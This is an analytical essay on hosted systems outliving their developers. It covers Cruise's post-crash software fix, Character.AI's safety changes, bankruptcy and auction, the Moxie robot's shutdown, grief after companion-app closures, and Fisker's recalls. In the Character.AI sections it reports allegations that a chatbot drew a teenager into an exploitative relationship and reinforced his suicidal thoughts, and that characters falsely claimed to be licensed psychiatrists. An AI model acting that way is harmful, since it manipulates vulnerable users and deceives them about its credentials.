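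The lesson of 2 October is hard to apply to Super Cruise, because the person in the driving seat decides what to do after an impact and would presumably get out and look. GM's software will not again have to detect whether someone is lying under the vehicle until GM lets drivers stop watching the road, which it intends to do on its way to fully autonomous personal cars. By then the engineers who remember the San Francisco crash may have left. The cars will also belong to customers, so GM will no longer be able to deal with a serious fault by taking its own fleet off the road.

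### Whether the loop worked

There is a good case that "ship, learn, fix" worked as its defenders promise. A rare fault appeared while the fleet was still small, engineers traced it from the recordings, and Cruise had a correction within a month. The injured woman received a substantial settlement. In the terms of the earlier model, the fix came more than a year before the exit and the system's residual life was zero, so abandoned Cruise cars posed no danger to pedestrians on Market Street in 2025.

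Nobody found out much about how well the correction worked. Replaying the crash can show that the updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October, but not how it would respond to the next odd collision, or whether a car that stays put more often would cause other accidents by blocking traffic. Supervised driving is a poor test of this, because a human supervisor would take over after any serious impact. The update also dealt only with what happens after a collision, so it did not address a contributing cause that Exponent had identified, the software's failure to anticipate that the woman might end up in the car's lane.

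Cruise could not have settled these questions quickly even if it had stayed in business. Ruling out a fault that occurs once in 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles, by the same arithmetic that produced RAND's figure of 275 million. That is roughly 60 times what Cruise had driven by the time of the crash, so GM's decision ended the collection of this evidence near its start. But a few million driverless miles on the new software could have exposed any common fault the update had introduced.

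Other developers can read Exponent's account and check how their own cars respond when a person is lying low against the front bumper. Cruise removed confidential details before publishing it, including parts of the description of how the software detected collisions and chose its response. Competitors therefore get a clear warning about the problem, but not a tested design for handling it.

In the earlier model, a developer has learned its lesson once it has made the fix. Cruise's case suggests adding a stage in which the developer checks the fix in real use, and the developer can exit during that stage too. In the worked example, the developer makes the repair before leaving 75% of the time. If checking it takes another 24 months on average, the developer completes both only 45% of the time.

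## Character.AI: safety changes, bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI, a chatbot service with more than 21 million US accounts, is meant to keep running without its developer. Cruise's repaired software needed no new maintainer because its robotaxis stayed parked after the company's owner gave up on them. Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, less than a year after it stopped users under 18 from chatting freely with its characters. In December, a newly formed company won the auction for the service. If the court approves the sale, keeping the safety changes in place will depend on a buyer that did not make them.

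### The founders leave before the first lawsuit

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* explains that users create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for others to talk to. Some are cartoon figures or celebrities, and others have presented themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors. The characters run on the company's own servers.

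Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI. She alleged that a manipulative chatbot had drawn Setzer into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot caused his death.

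Both founders left for Google in August 2024, between the death and the lawsuit. Google also hired some of their researchers and licensed the company's technology. It paid $2.7 billion, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026). Microsoft had made a similar deal with Inflection, another chatbot developer, earlier that year. Such deals may let the larger firm avoid the merger review that would come with buying the whole company.

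The fee usually goes mostly to the start-up's investors. Two years later, Character.AI put its total assets at between $50 million and $100 million, so little of Google's money can have been left there.

The deal left Character.AI responsible for a product whose inventors now worked elsewhere. The company stopped developing its own models and switched to open-source ones from Meta, DeepSeek and others, according to Sacra, a private-company research firm. This made research cheaper. The remaining staff could still adapt the new models and control who used them, but they presumably knew less about why the models behaved as they did.

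Even so, the company introduced its main restrictions on minors after the founders had left. Barring a group of users takes much less expertise than training a model to respond safely to a distressed teenager, so losing key staff may hamper safety training more than it hampers access restrictions.

The founders and Google still faced lawsuits after the founders left. A complaint filed in Texas in December 2024 named the founders, Google, its parent Alphabet, and Character Technologies. Kentucky later sued Character Technologies and both founders. Google was also a party to the settlement with Garcia. Because a settlement sets no precedent, it remains unclear how far a firm that licenses a technology and hires its inventors is liable for the product they left behind.

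### Safety changes under pressure

In December 2024 Character.AI announced a separate, more restrictive model for users under 18. In June 2025 it asked to appeal a ruling in a case over a teenager's suicide, arguing that users have a constitutional right to receive information from AI applications, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025).

That September, a parent testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) about their autistic teenage son, who had downloaded the app in 2023. The parent described what followed as "online grooming and psychological abuse".

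The largest change came a month later, on 29 October 2025, when the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and start checking users' ages, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. Until then it would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually reduce the limit to zero. The age checks could involve biometric scans or government identity documents. The company also promised a nonprofit laboratory for AI safety research. In 2026 it outlined further measures, including mental health resources for users who mention suicide or self-harm, closer monitoring of conversations, and a way for users to block one another.

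The ban took effect 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after Garcia's lawsuit. Unlike makers of cars and implants, Character.AI could reach every user with a change on its servers. The delay shows that a company able to deliver a fix quickly may still be slow to decide on one. Lawsuits and investigations seem to have done much to force the decision. Several states had begun investigating after the 2024 lawsuit, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Texas Attorney General was examining how Character.AI and 14 other companies treated minors' privacy and safety, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was looking into chatbots' effects on children, according to Fortune (2026).

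It is less clear how well the changes worked. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but the planned age checks raised doubts from the start, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Kentucky's attorney general alleged in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the limit covered only users who reported being minors. If so, a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date could keep chatting.

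Other faults also affected adults. Pennsylvania found characters that claimed to be licensed psychiatrists, including one that gave an invalid state licence number. In May 2026 the state asked a court to stop what it called the company's unauthorised practice of medicine.

On 7 January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Kentucky, which thought Character.AI's safety changes were inadequate, sued the company on 8 January. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) described the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot.

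### A company that nobody would buy whole

A hosted chatbot costs money each time someone uses it, even if that person pays nothing. Character.AI sold subscriptions and was testing advertising, but by 2025 it was considering a sale or a new funding round, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

Character.AI's bankers approached 28 potential buyers and received one offer, which was unusable (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). The company's banker blamed the lawsuits and the regulatory risk. The banker had reason to blame something other than the price or the sales effort, but the explanation is plausible because anyone who bought the whole company would have taken on its legal troubles.

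Safety therefore affected the company's survival in at least one way, because the alleged harms led to lawsuits that deterred buyers who might have kept the company going. The ban on minors may also have cost it money. People who gave an age under 18 hold about 2.1 million of the 21 million US accounts, and some adults may have left because of the age checks. There is no good evidence that the ban itself caused the bankruptcy. Still, a company with little cash has a reason to delay any repair that drives users away. The earlier model leaves out this problem because it assumes that fixes don't drive users away.

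On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware, estimating its assets and liabilities each at between $50 million and $100 million. Disney, which had signed a services agreement with the company in September and had paid it $7.5 million, was already prepared to buy part of the business. It offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. The offer did not include the app, so the service might have closed if nobody had bid for the rest of the business.

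Disney had also budgeted $180 million for Character.AI's staff, nine times what it offered the company, according to earlier coverage by the news site PPC Land cited in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026). If Disney spends that money on hiring them, the arrangement will resemble Google's in 2024, with a large firm licensing the technology and taking key people while somebody else keeps the chatbots running.

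### What Chapter 11 does to the claims

Filing for Chapter 11 automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company and most attempts to collect its debts. The pause normally protects only the bankrupt company, so families could still sue Google or the founders unless the court extended the pause to them. Governments can continue to enforce consumer and safety laws, although they cannot collect fines outside the bankruptcy. Kentucky and Pennsylvania could therefore keep seeking court orders to change how the chatbots behaved.

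But an order against Character Technologies would achieve little once another company ran the chatbots. The company told users in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (Character.AI Team, 2026) that it planned to sell substantially all its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". In such a sale, the court lets the buyer take the assets without most of the seller's past liabilities. People with claims against the seller must seek payment from the money the buyer paid.

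There is a good argument for protecting the buyer from earlier lawsuits. A buyer that had to accept an unknown number of them would offer less, or nothing, leaving less money for the people suing. The lawsuits against Character.AI put off buyers before the bankruptcy, but the auction attracted at least two bidders for the platform. The protection may not explain all of the new interest, since the bankruptcy may also have drawn attention to a cheap asset.

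The argument against it is that the new owner gets a working product at a price that may not reflect the harm the product has done. Future buyers and investors then have less reason to care how safely a start-up behaves, because bankruptcy can separate the product from liability for past harm.

This protection has limits. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, a new company bought its main business free and clear. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the sale could not block certain claims over faulty ignition switches, because the old company knew or should have known of the danger and had not properly notified the affected owners. A Character.AI user who discovers only after the sale that the chatbot had already done harm might try a similar argument. The buyer will also have to obey the law once it takes over, and it can be liable for harm it causes by running the service.

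Many of the company's creditors will probably receive less than they are owed. Disney's $20 million and the $24.7 million in cash from the winning bid for the platform come to about $45 million, and the costs of the bankruptcy come out of that first. The company estimated its liabilities at $50 million or more. It may have other assets, though, and the buyer is to take over some of its debts.

Those creditors could include families, because any settlement money that Character.AI still owed when it filed would normally become another claim against the bankrupt company. Jones dates the final dismissal of Garcia's case to October 2026, the month of the bankruptcy and nine months after the settlement was announced. Families who also settled with Google can turn to a solvent company for payment, an option that someone injured by an ordinary start-up would not have.

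### The fight over the privacy ombudsman

The chats were among the company's most valuable and most sensitive assets. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the sale would also include users' internet addresses, location data and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

Under US bankruptcy law, a company that told customers it would not pass on their personal information may sell it only if the sale fits that policy, or if a judge approves the sale after a consumer privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise the court. Before approving, the judge must consider the circumstances of the sale and find that no one has shown it would break other laws. The ombudsman can examine what customers would gain or lose and suggest less damaging alternatives, but cannot veto the sale.

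Whether Character.AI needed an ombudsman therefore depended largely on what it had promised. The company argued that its privacy policy allowed the transfer. The states quoted another line in the policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Both could be right about the wording, since privacy policies often promise not to sell data but separately allow a transfer if the business changes owners. Teenagers who confided in a chatbot probably did not understand the difference.

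On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for an ombudsman. At a hearing three days later, Judge Brendan Shannon did not require one but encouraged the company to consider it, according to the anoni.net community's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson on 18 November. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that North Carolina's attorney general said the ombudsman would review any sale involving user accounts, chats, AI-related assets or the operation of the platform. That remit may include some safety measures, though an expert in data privacy is not necessarily the best judge of how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user.

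The appointment came 13 days before the auction, and Jones argued that the timetable was too short. He wanted the court to pause the sale of the data and the models until it knew how the company had built them. But he accepted that the court would want to sell before the assets lost value. A chatbot service can lose users and staff within weeks, so a long investigation might have left much less to sell or ended the service.

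### What the states asked for

The states had objected from the beginning. On 14 October, two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale of the app or its data would have to meet nine conditions. According to Rijo, they included:

- effective age checks
- taking down any character that pretends to be a doctor, lawyer or therapist
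- no use of chats to train models unless users had consented to it
- advertising opt-outs that apply to a user's whole account instead of a single device

These conditions went beyond privacy, and the first two would have made safety measures terms of the sale. The states thought this necessary because the company had restricted minors voluntarily, so a future owner could reverse the restrictions, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

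The court did not include the nine conditions in the rules for the sale. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule objections to the bidding procedures, and that the model contract the company filed on 5 November contained none of the conditions. The contract also excluded investigations and objections by attorneys general from its definition of a "material adverse effect", its test for a serious problem with the business.

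By late November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, reports that it also objected to Disney's licence. In *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026), the states objected that the platform's buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the data to another owner without telling anyone. They also argued that the chatbot service itself appeared to break their consumer protection laws. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

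The states also asked the court to exclude models trained on that data. Character.AI states in its documentation that it trains models on users' interactions. Deleting a chat does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it, and someone may be able to extract personal details from the model. The states cited earlier cases in which the FTC ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2022, for example, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy models built with information collected from children under 13.

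That remedy would be hard to apply without damaging the platform. A buyer who received the app without its models would have to replace them before it could serve anybody. The company had told its proposed buyer that it kept records of the source of each model's training data and which consents applied. If those records are good, the court could remove only the affected models; otherwise, it would have to choose between letting the buyer have all the models and destroying some that may have been lawful.

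The risk scores pose a different problem. A new operator needs to know that a suicidal user has been in danger before to protect that user, but someone could also use the same record to exploit them. Leaving the scores out of the sale would protect privacy but erase part of what the company had learned about who was at risk. Strict limits on who may use the scores, and for what, would protect these users better than deletion or an unrestricted transfer.

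### The November contract

Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the platform on 14 November, a day after the bidder was formed in Delaware. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million and agreed to take over certain liabilities. Character.AI asked to keep the name of the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of accepting the bid. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

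The two sides signed a 60-page contract on 16 November. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, compares it with the model contract filed 11 days earlier. The signed version added promises by Character.AI about users' consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with the attorneys general. These promises were all to expire when the sale closed.

The expiry matters less than it may seem, because these were "representations", a seller's statements about the condition of what it is selling. They give the buyer some protection if, for example, the seller has misdescribed its age checks, but they do not oblige anyone to continue the checks. Users would probably have been unable to enforce them even if they had lasted for years. Keeping the safeguards in place would have required promises in the contract about what the buyer would do after closing,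 and there were none on privacy or safety.

The contract also required the court's approval order to let the chats and account data transfer without anyone's further consent, and to find that the buyer was not liable for "any user interactions" before closing. The order could not impose any duties on the buyer that the buyer had not accepted.

The finding on liability follows from how a free-and-clear sale works, but it fits a chatbot poorly. A factory's new owner can usually show which goods it made, but a conversation with a chatbot may continue for months, and the company wants users to keep their characters and chat histories "without interruption". Suppose a user begins a harmful relationship with a character in November and comes to harm in February. The buyer would be liable for what the character did after the closing, while liability for the earlier months would stay with a bankrupt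 company that had sold its business. A court might find it very hard to decide which messages caused the harm.

The last condition limits the judge less than its wording suggests. Judge Shannon can still refuse to approve the sale unless the buyer accepts some safeguards. He had already used this kind of pressure to get Octave's name. The buyer could withdraw instead, and then the creditors might get less or the service might close. The case for adding safeguards is stronger when another bidder is waiting, as one was after the auction.

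### The auction and the minors' accounts

The auction took place on 1 December, 50 days after the bankruptcy filing. Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the brand, apps and models, with a bid of over $32 million, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that $24.7 million of the bid was in cash. Disney won its licence for $20 million. Immersive Holdings can buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs is not completed.

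The sale still needs court approval. Judge Shannon is due to consider it on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both deals around 31 December. Octave's venture fund, Octave Fund I, wholly owns the winning bidder, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

The company denied that the deal was a sale of user data. It said that Smirks and Pangs was buying the service to run it, and that users' information was moving so that they could keep their accounts. It also announced that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. This was a concession to the states, which had objected in November to a sale that included those accounts.

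Excluding minors' accounts from the sale depends on the age checks, because the company can leave out an account only if it knows that the user is a minor. If Kentucky is right that the ban covers only users who report their age truthfully, the terms of the sale would have the same gap, and the chats of children who claimed to be adults could be transferred with everyone else's. Accounts opened by children who have since turned 18 may also now count as adult accounts, even though they contain conversations from childhood.

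If the excluded accounts stay with the bankrupt company, someone will have to secure or delete about 2.1 million records at a firm with no continuing business and a shrinking staff. The buyer will still get the models, including any trained on minors' chats.

Hosted systems often stop running once their developer fails or leaves, but Character.AI is an exception because its users are valuable to a buyer. Closing the service would have ended the hazard, as parking Cruise's fleet did, but it would also have cost creditors the platform's sale price and deprived many adults of a service they use without evident harm. A bankruptcy court tries to get a good price for the assets, which usually favours keeping a popular service running.

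### Who has to keep each safeguard

The company said that Smirks and Pangs was "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" it had upheld. The table shows what else would oblige the buyer to keep each measure, based on the November contract and the changes announced after the auction. The court may add duties when it rules on the sale.

| Measure | What would bind the buyer |
|---|---|
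| Separate model for under-18s (2024) | No known duty; the chat ban largely replaced it |
| Ban on open-ended chat for under-18s (2025) | No promise in the contract; consumer protection law may restrict harmful chats |
| Age checks (2025) | No promise in the contract; the seller's own statements about them expire at closing |
| Crisis resources for users who mention suicide | Companion-chatbot laws in some states, including California |
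| Monitoring of conversations and tools to block users | No specific promise in the contract |
| Nonprofit safety laboratory | No known duty to fund it |
| Exclusion of under-18 accounts from the sale | The terms of the sale |
| Existing privacy policy and deletion requests | No promise in the contract; privacy laws where they apply |

No one is clearly required to maintain most of the company's own safety measures. The crisis resources are the best protected because California has, since January 2026, required companion-chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. That duty applies to whoever runs the service, regardless of the sale contract. The states told the court that the platform could not be transferred without the safeguards such laws require.

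The buyer's commitment has some value. If Smirks and Pangs repeats it to users and then breaks it, an attorney general could accuse the buyer of deception. But the wording is vague, and the states dispute that the existing standards were high. A commitment to keep those standards would not require the buyer to repair the age checks.

The buyer seems unlikely to suddenly restore open-ended chat for minors while 42 attorneys general are watching, since it would be responsible for any new harm and could not blame the previous owner. A gradual decline in safety is easier to imagine. The buyer might accept weaker proof of age or employ fewer people to review conversations, and outsiders would have trouble noticing either change.

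The earlier model treated a fix as permanent, but the owner of a hosted system can undo one as easily as the developer made it. Suppose a repaired service will run for another 60 months after its sale, and the buyer has a one-in-five chance of reversing the repair at once. This adds 12 months' worth of harm on average. In the worked example, that equals the harm expected before the repair if the developer could never leave. A record that lists the fault as fixed on the day of the sale would leave out this added harm.

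Even a well-intentioned buyer may also struggle to maintain the safeguards without the staff who ran them. In November, the contract required the buyer to hire only one Character.AI employee, the company's top lawyer. Smirks and Pangs may still hire the safety staff, and it will need engineers to keep the service running. But if Disney wants the same people and can pay more, Smirks and Pangs may have to learn how the age checks and monitoring work from whatever documents they leave.

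According to the states, Character.AI gave bidders information about its safety failures and possible legal trouble that it had not shared with the court, the states or its users. A careful buyer could use that information to make the service safer. Other chatbot developers, who also have teenage users, would learn nothing from it unless the court or the company made it public.

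## Moxie robots, Fisker cars and Second Sight implants: products left with their buyers

Customers still have a physical product after its maker closes. Some products stop working within weeks because they depend on the maker's servers, while others run for years with nobody to repair them. Moxie, a talking robot for children, needed its maker's servers and could keep working only in homes where a parent set up a replacement server. The Fisker Ocean, an electric car, and the Argus II, a retinal implant made by Second Sight, kept working after their makers could no longer support them.

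The car and the implant come from outside AI development, but they are useful comparisons because they are better documented. A court and a safety regulator dealt publicly with Fisker's unfinished repairs, and journalists interviewed Second Sight's patients about what happened when their equipment broke.

### Moxie's last weeks

Embodied designed Moxie, a blue robot about a foot tall, to teach young children skills such as taking turns and managing their emotions. Many of its users were autistic or otherwise neurodivergent. The robot relied on remote servers and language models to understand a child and reply. It had held more than four million conversations since 2020 and reached tens of thousands of US families, according to *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025).

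In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing and would not refund owners, who had typically paid $799, as Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* explains that a lead investor had withdrawn from a critical funding round at the last minute, much as one had at Starsky. Moxie would probably stop working within days, and repairs, warranties, customer support and the parents' app would end too. Families paying in instalments had to contact their lenders about the payments.

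Embodied gave parents a letter from the "Global Robotics Lab" to help them explain the closure to their children in an age-appropriate way. The company would have no staff to answer further questions. Its terms of service allowed it to stop without notice, and it described the announcement as a courtesy.

Some children were very upset about losing their Moxie robots. Longreads (2026), introducing Sara Harrison's MIT Technology Review feature, quotes a child wailing in a TikTok video, "I don't want her to leave". A parent hoped for "a couple days to say goodbye". According to Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'*, owners offered to pay much higher subscription fees, and some reportedly suggested buying the company.

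Without a replacement for the servers, Moxie's residual life would have been zero, so no child would have talked to a faulty robot that nobody was maintaining. The developer could no longer pay for repairs, so the third premise of "ship, learn, fix" had failed. But the shutdown would also have removed any hazard that needed repairing, which makes it a good outcome by the measure used so far.

### OpenMoxie, and who looks after the child

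In its first notice, Embodied said that Moxie's cloud services could not be "replicated locally". Within weeks it was trying to replicate much of their function locally, which AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last-minute open-sourcing effort* called an eleventh-hour attempt. The result was OpenMoxie, software that lets a computer in the owner's home do much of the work of Embodied's servers.

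Owners first had to install a final update from Embodied. The company warned in its *OpenMoxie Release* that its servers would close by 30 January, about seven weeks after the original announcement. *Tips for purchasing a Moxie robot from the M3GAN 2.0 movie*, a hobby-forum guide for second-hand buyers, warned that a robot that missed the update might be useless and suggested asking the Embodied staff who ran the OpenMoxie forum on Reddit. So a few people who understood the robot were apparently still helping, although the company had promised no support.

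According to DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's code and instructions, a family has to install server software on a computer, type commands into a terminal and open a paid account with OpenAI, which converts the child's speech to text and generates the replies. Several activities are missing, and there is no parents' app, but parents can control the robot's schedule, remove activities their child dislikes and write simple conversations.

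OpenMoxie replaced Embodied's cloud with OpenAI's. If OpenAI retires the model that the software uses, somebody will have to adapt the code, and the robot may then behave differently. Families who kept their robots working after Embodied's exit now depend on a volunteer project and on OpenAI, which never agreed to support Moxie.

Responsibility for the child's safety is harder to trace than it was in 2024. Embodied disclaimed liability, promised no patches and did not claim that OpenMoxie complied with Federal Trade Commission guidelines or consumer protection rules. Its notice left compliance to the user. The volunteers work unpaid and without a contract. OpenAI can filter what its models produce, but it may not know that a six-year-old is talking to them through a toy. Responsibility therefore falls to the parent, who now operates a children's AI service and may not know how to test it.

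Some parents will monitor the robot well, since they can read what it has been saying in the log files on the home computer. But if a software change made Moxie respond badly when a child mentions being hurt, one family might notice and report it on Reddit, and a volunteer might correct the code the same evening. Every other family would still have the fault until someone in the house downloaded the new version. The second and fourth premises, that the developer hears of a fault and can deliver the fix to every copy, now depend on volunteers and families reading a forum.

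Yang and colleagues called OpenMoxie damage control. They said it shifted responsibility for a crisis Embodied had created onto families "ill-equipped to manage it". In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) examined Embodied's announcements and owners' online reactions and also concluded that the emotional and technical burdens had fallen on parents. These criticisms are fair to make of Embodied, which had sold a companion for vulnerable children without a plan for its own closure, but they are weaker against OpenMoxie, since the alternative in January 2025 was a robot that did nothing.

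People disagree about what Embodied owed these families. Yang and colleagues showed 72 US adults a four-minute video of children reacting to the shutdown and asked who was responsible for the children's suffering. Participants most often blamed the company, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. They split almost evenly over whether the company should have to continue the service. Supporters suggested that the robot should keep some basic functions without a server, while opponents cited business realities and the risk of unhealthy dependence. The video probably increased sympathy for the children, which makes the opposition more notable.

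A family that completes the OpenMoxie setup could plausibly use the robot for another two to five years, but this is a guess. Yang and colleagues cite a four-year study of 19 families with reading robots, in which 18 kept the robot even after the children had outgrown it. However, keeping a robot is different from talking to it every day, and motors and batteries wear out. Two to five years is longer than the average repair time of 12 months in the earlier worked example, so by the threshold derived there, an unrepaired OpenMoxie robot could do more harm than one whose maker had never left. This applies only to robots with a harmful fault, and there is no good evidence on how many have one.

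### Soulmate, and the harm of switching off

Moxie's closure also shows that the model leaves out any harm from the shutdown itself. The best evidence of such harm comes from adults who used companion apps.

Soulmate, an app that let people create an AI companion and talk to it by text, shut down in September 2023 after about a week's notice. Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines, saw users discussing the closure and obtained ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American. Banks collected written answers from 58 users in the days before and after the app closed.

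Most users described a complicated loss, both emotional and technological, and spoke of it as a metaphorical or even literal death. Many made plans with the companion they were about to lose. They most often coped by saving the companion's personality and recreating it on another service. Syracuse University's iSchool, where Banks works, reported that users' reactions ranged from disappointment to deep distress.

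How people coped depended partly on what they thought the companion was. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) summarises research in which users who thought the persona could move tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who thought it belonged to the app mourned an irrevocable death. Moving a companion is rarely easy, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that there are no industry standards for transferring one between services.

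The 58 people volunteered through an online forum for Soulmate users, so they were probably more attached than the average user. The study is good evidence that a shutdown can cause grief, but it cannot show how common that is.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect on a larger scale. The researchers compiled 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company closed, changed or restricted an AI companion, including the shutdowns of Soulmate and Moxie. For the 19 events with enough data, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used software to detect signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and to score expressions of grief. To allow for wider changes in mood, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

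Anxiety, stress and suicidal language rose as soon as a disruption began, and grief intensified. Several of these reactions were worse when the change removed something users relied on to sustain the relationship, or when the company gave them no practical help. But the study measured posts, so some of the rise could have come from distressed users posting more while contented users stayed quiet. The classifiers can also mistake angry exaggeration for a sign of crisis. The result still supports the smaller study, because both found distress using very different methods.

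Eleven of the 30 events had commercial or organisational causes. In 11 events a service, character or model disappeared, and in eight of those the company gave users no practical help. Do and colleagues judged that Soulmate gave adequate notice but no practical help. They rated Moxie well on both, citing its advance notice and OpenMoxie. That rating is hard to reconcile with the experience of the parents Cagiltay and colleagues studied. The scale has only two values, so a set of technical instructions earns the same score as a carefully planned farewell.

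The distress can last for weeks. Replika, another companion app, stayed open but removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. The share of negative posts on Reddit stayed higher for close to a month, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of other technologies. However, the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on AI companions as a clinical disorder, according to the systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*.

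The model can include this harm as a one-off amount S, incurred at shutdown. The possibility of exit then raises expected harm when S exceeds h/λ, the harm users would have suffered while waiting for a repair. In the worked example, h/λ is 12 months' worth of harm. A shutdown that caused exactly this much harm would raise the expected total from 9h to 12h, cancelling the whole benefit of switching the system off.

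For a robotaxi, S is close to zero, because few people grieve when one is withdrawn. For a companion with mild faults and devoted users, S could easily exceed 12 months of harm. Some companions should still be shut down, because the attachment that makes a shutdown painful can also make the product dangerous while it is on, as Megan Garcia alleged in her lawsuit against Character.AI. A company could even encourage users to depend on its product, so that withdrawing it would hurt them, and then cite their distress as a reason to leave it running.

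A developer that is about to leave can reduce S at little cost by warning users. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they were warned that an interaction with an AI would end, especially if they were strongly attached. Embodied's servers ran for several weeks after the announcement, but the company had told families to expect only days, so many could not plan a goodbye.

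It may also help to make clear that the ending is final. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied about 800 Reddit posts on the loss of AI companions. People who thought the loss was reversible often tried repeatedly to bring the companion back, and one wrote of being unable to stop a "cyclical sequence of pain". Those who thought it was final more often reflected on it and moved on, although the paper's summary table lists repeated attempts at repair for one group who believed their companion had died permanently. If the pattern holds for children, a Moxie that returns with half its activities missing, and fails again when its software breaks, could be harder on some of them than a planned farewell.

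Soulmate left no known fault unrepaired, and its residual life was zero. Of the five premises, the fifth is the doubtful one, because there was no later Soulmate that the company could improve with whatever it had learned about how people become attached to its companions. Banks recorded some of this only because an outside researcher happened to be reading the forum that week.

### Fisker's unfinished recalls

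A Fisker Ocean keeps running after its maker stops operating. A contractor in Austria built roughly 11,000 of these electric SUVs for Fisker, a US start-up, before Fisker filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 17 June 2024. Fisker had begun delivering them to American customers only about a year earlier.

Customers' driving revealed many faults in that year. Owners complained, NHTSA opened investigations, and Fisker announced recalls around the time of the bankruptcy. The recalls covered software that could cut power to the wheels, door handles that could stick, and an electric water pump whose failure could also make the car lose power. The first two premises therefore held, because the problems appeared while the fleet was small, and the company heard about them.

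A software fix costs little per car once engineers have written it, but replacing a door handle or pump takes a part and a mechanic. In September 2024 Fisker told owners that it would provide the parts but that they would have to pay for the labour. US law requires carmakers to repair safety defects free of charge, and the Justice Department objected to Fisker's liquidation plan on NHTSA's behalf. Fisker backed away from the demand. However, a company in liquidation can keep a promise of free repairs only if enough money has been set aside to pay for them.

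Meanwhile, American Lease, a New York firm that leases cars to ride-hailing drivers, agreed to pay Fisker up to $46.25 million for more than 3,000 unsold Oceans. In October it learned that Fisker could not simply move the cars' data and connections to a server American Lease controlled. An Ocean can still drive without a connection to the right servers, but its phone app stops working and it cannot receive software fixes over the air. American Lease eventually agreed to pay about $2.5 million more for five years of access to the technology.

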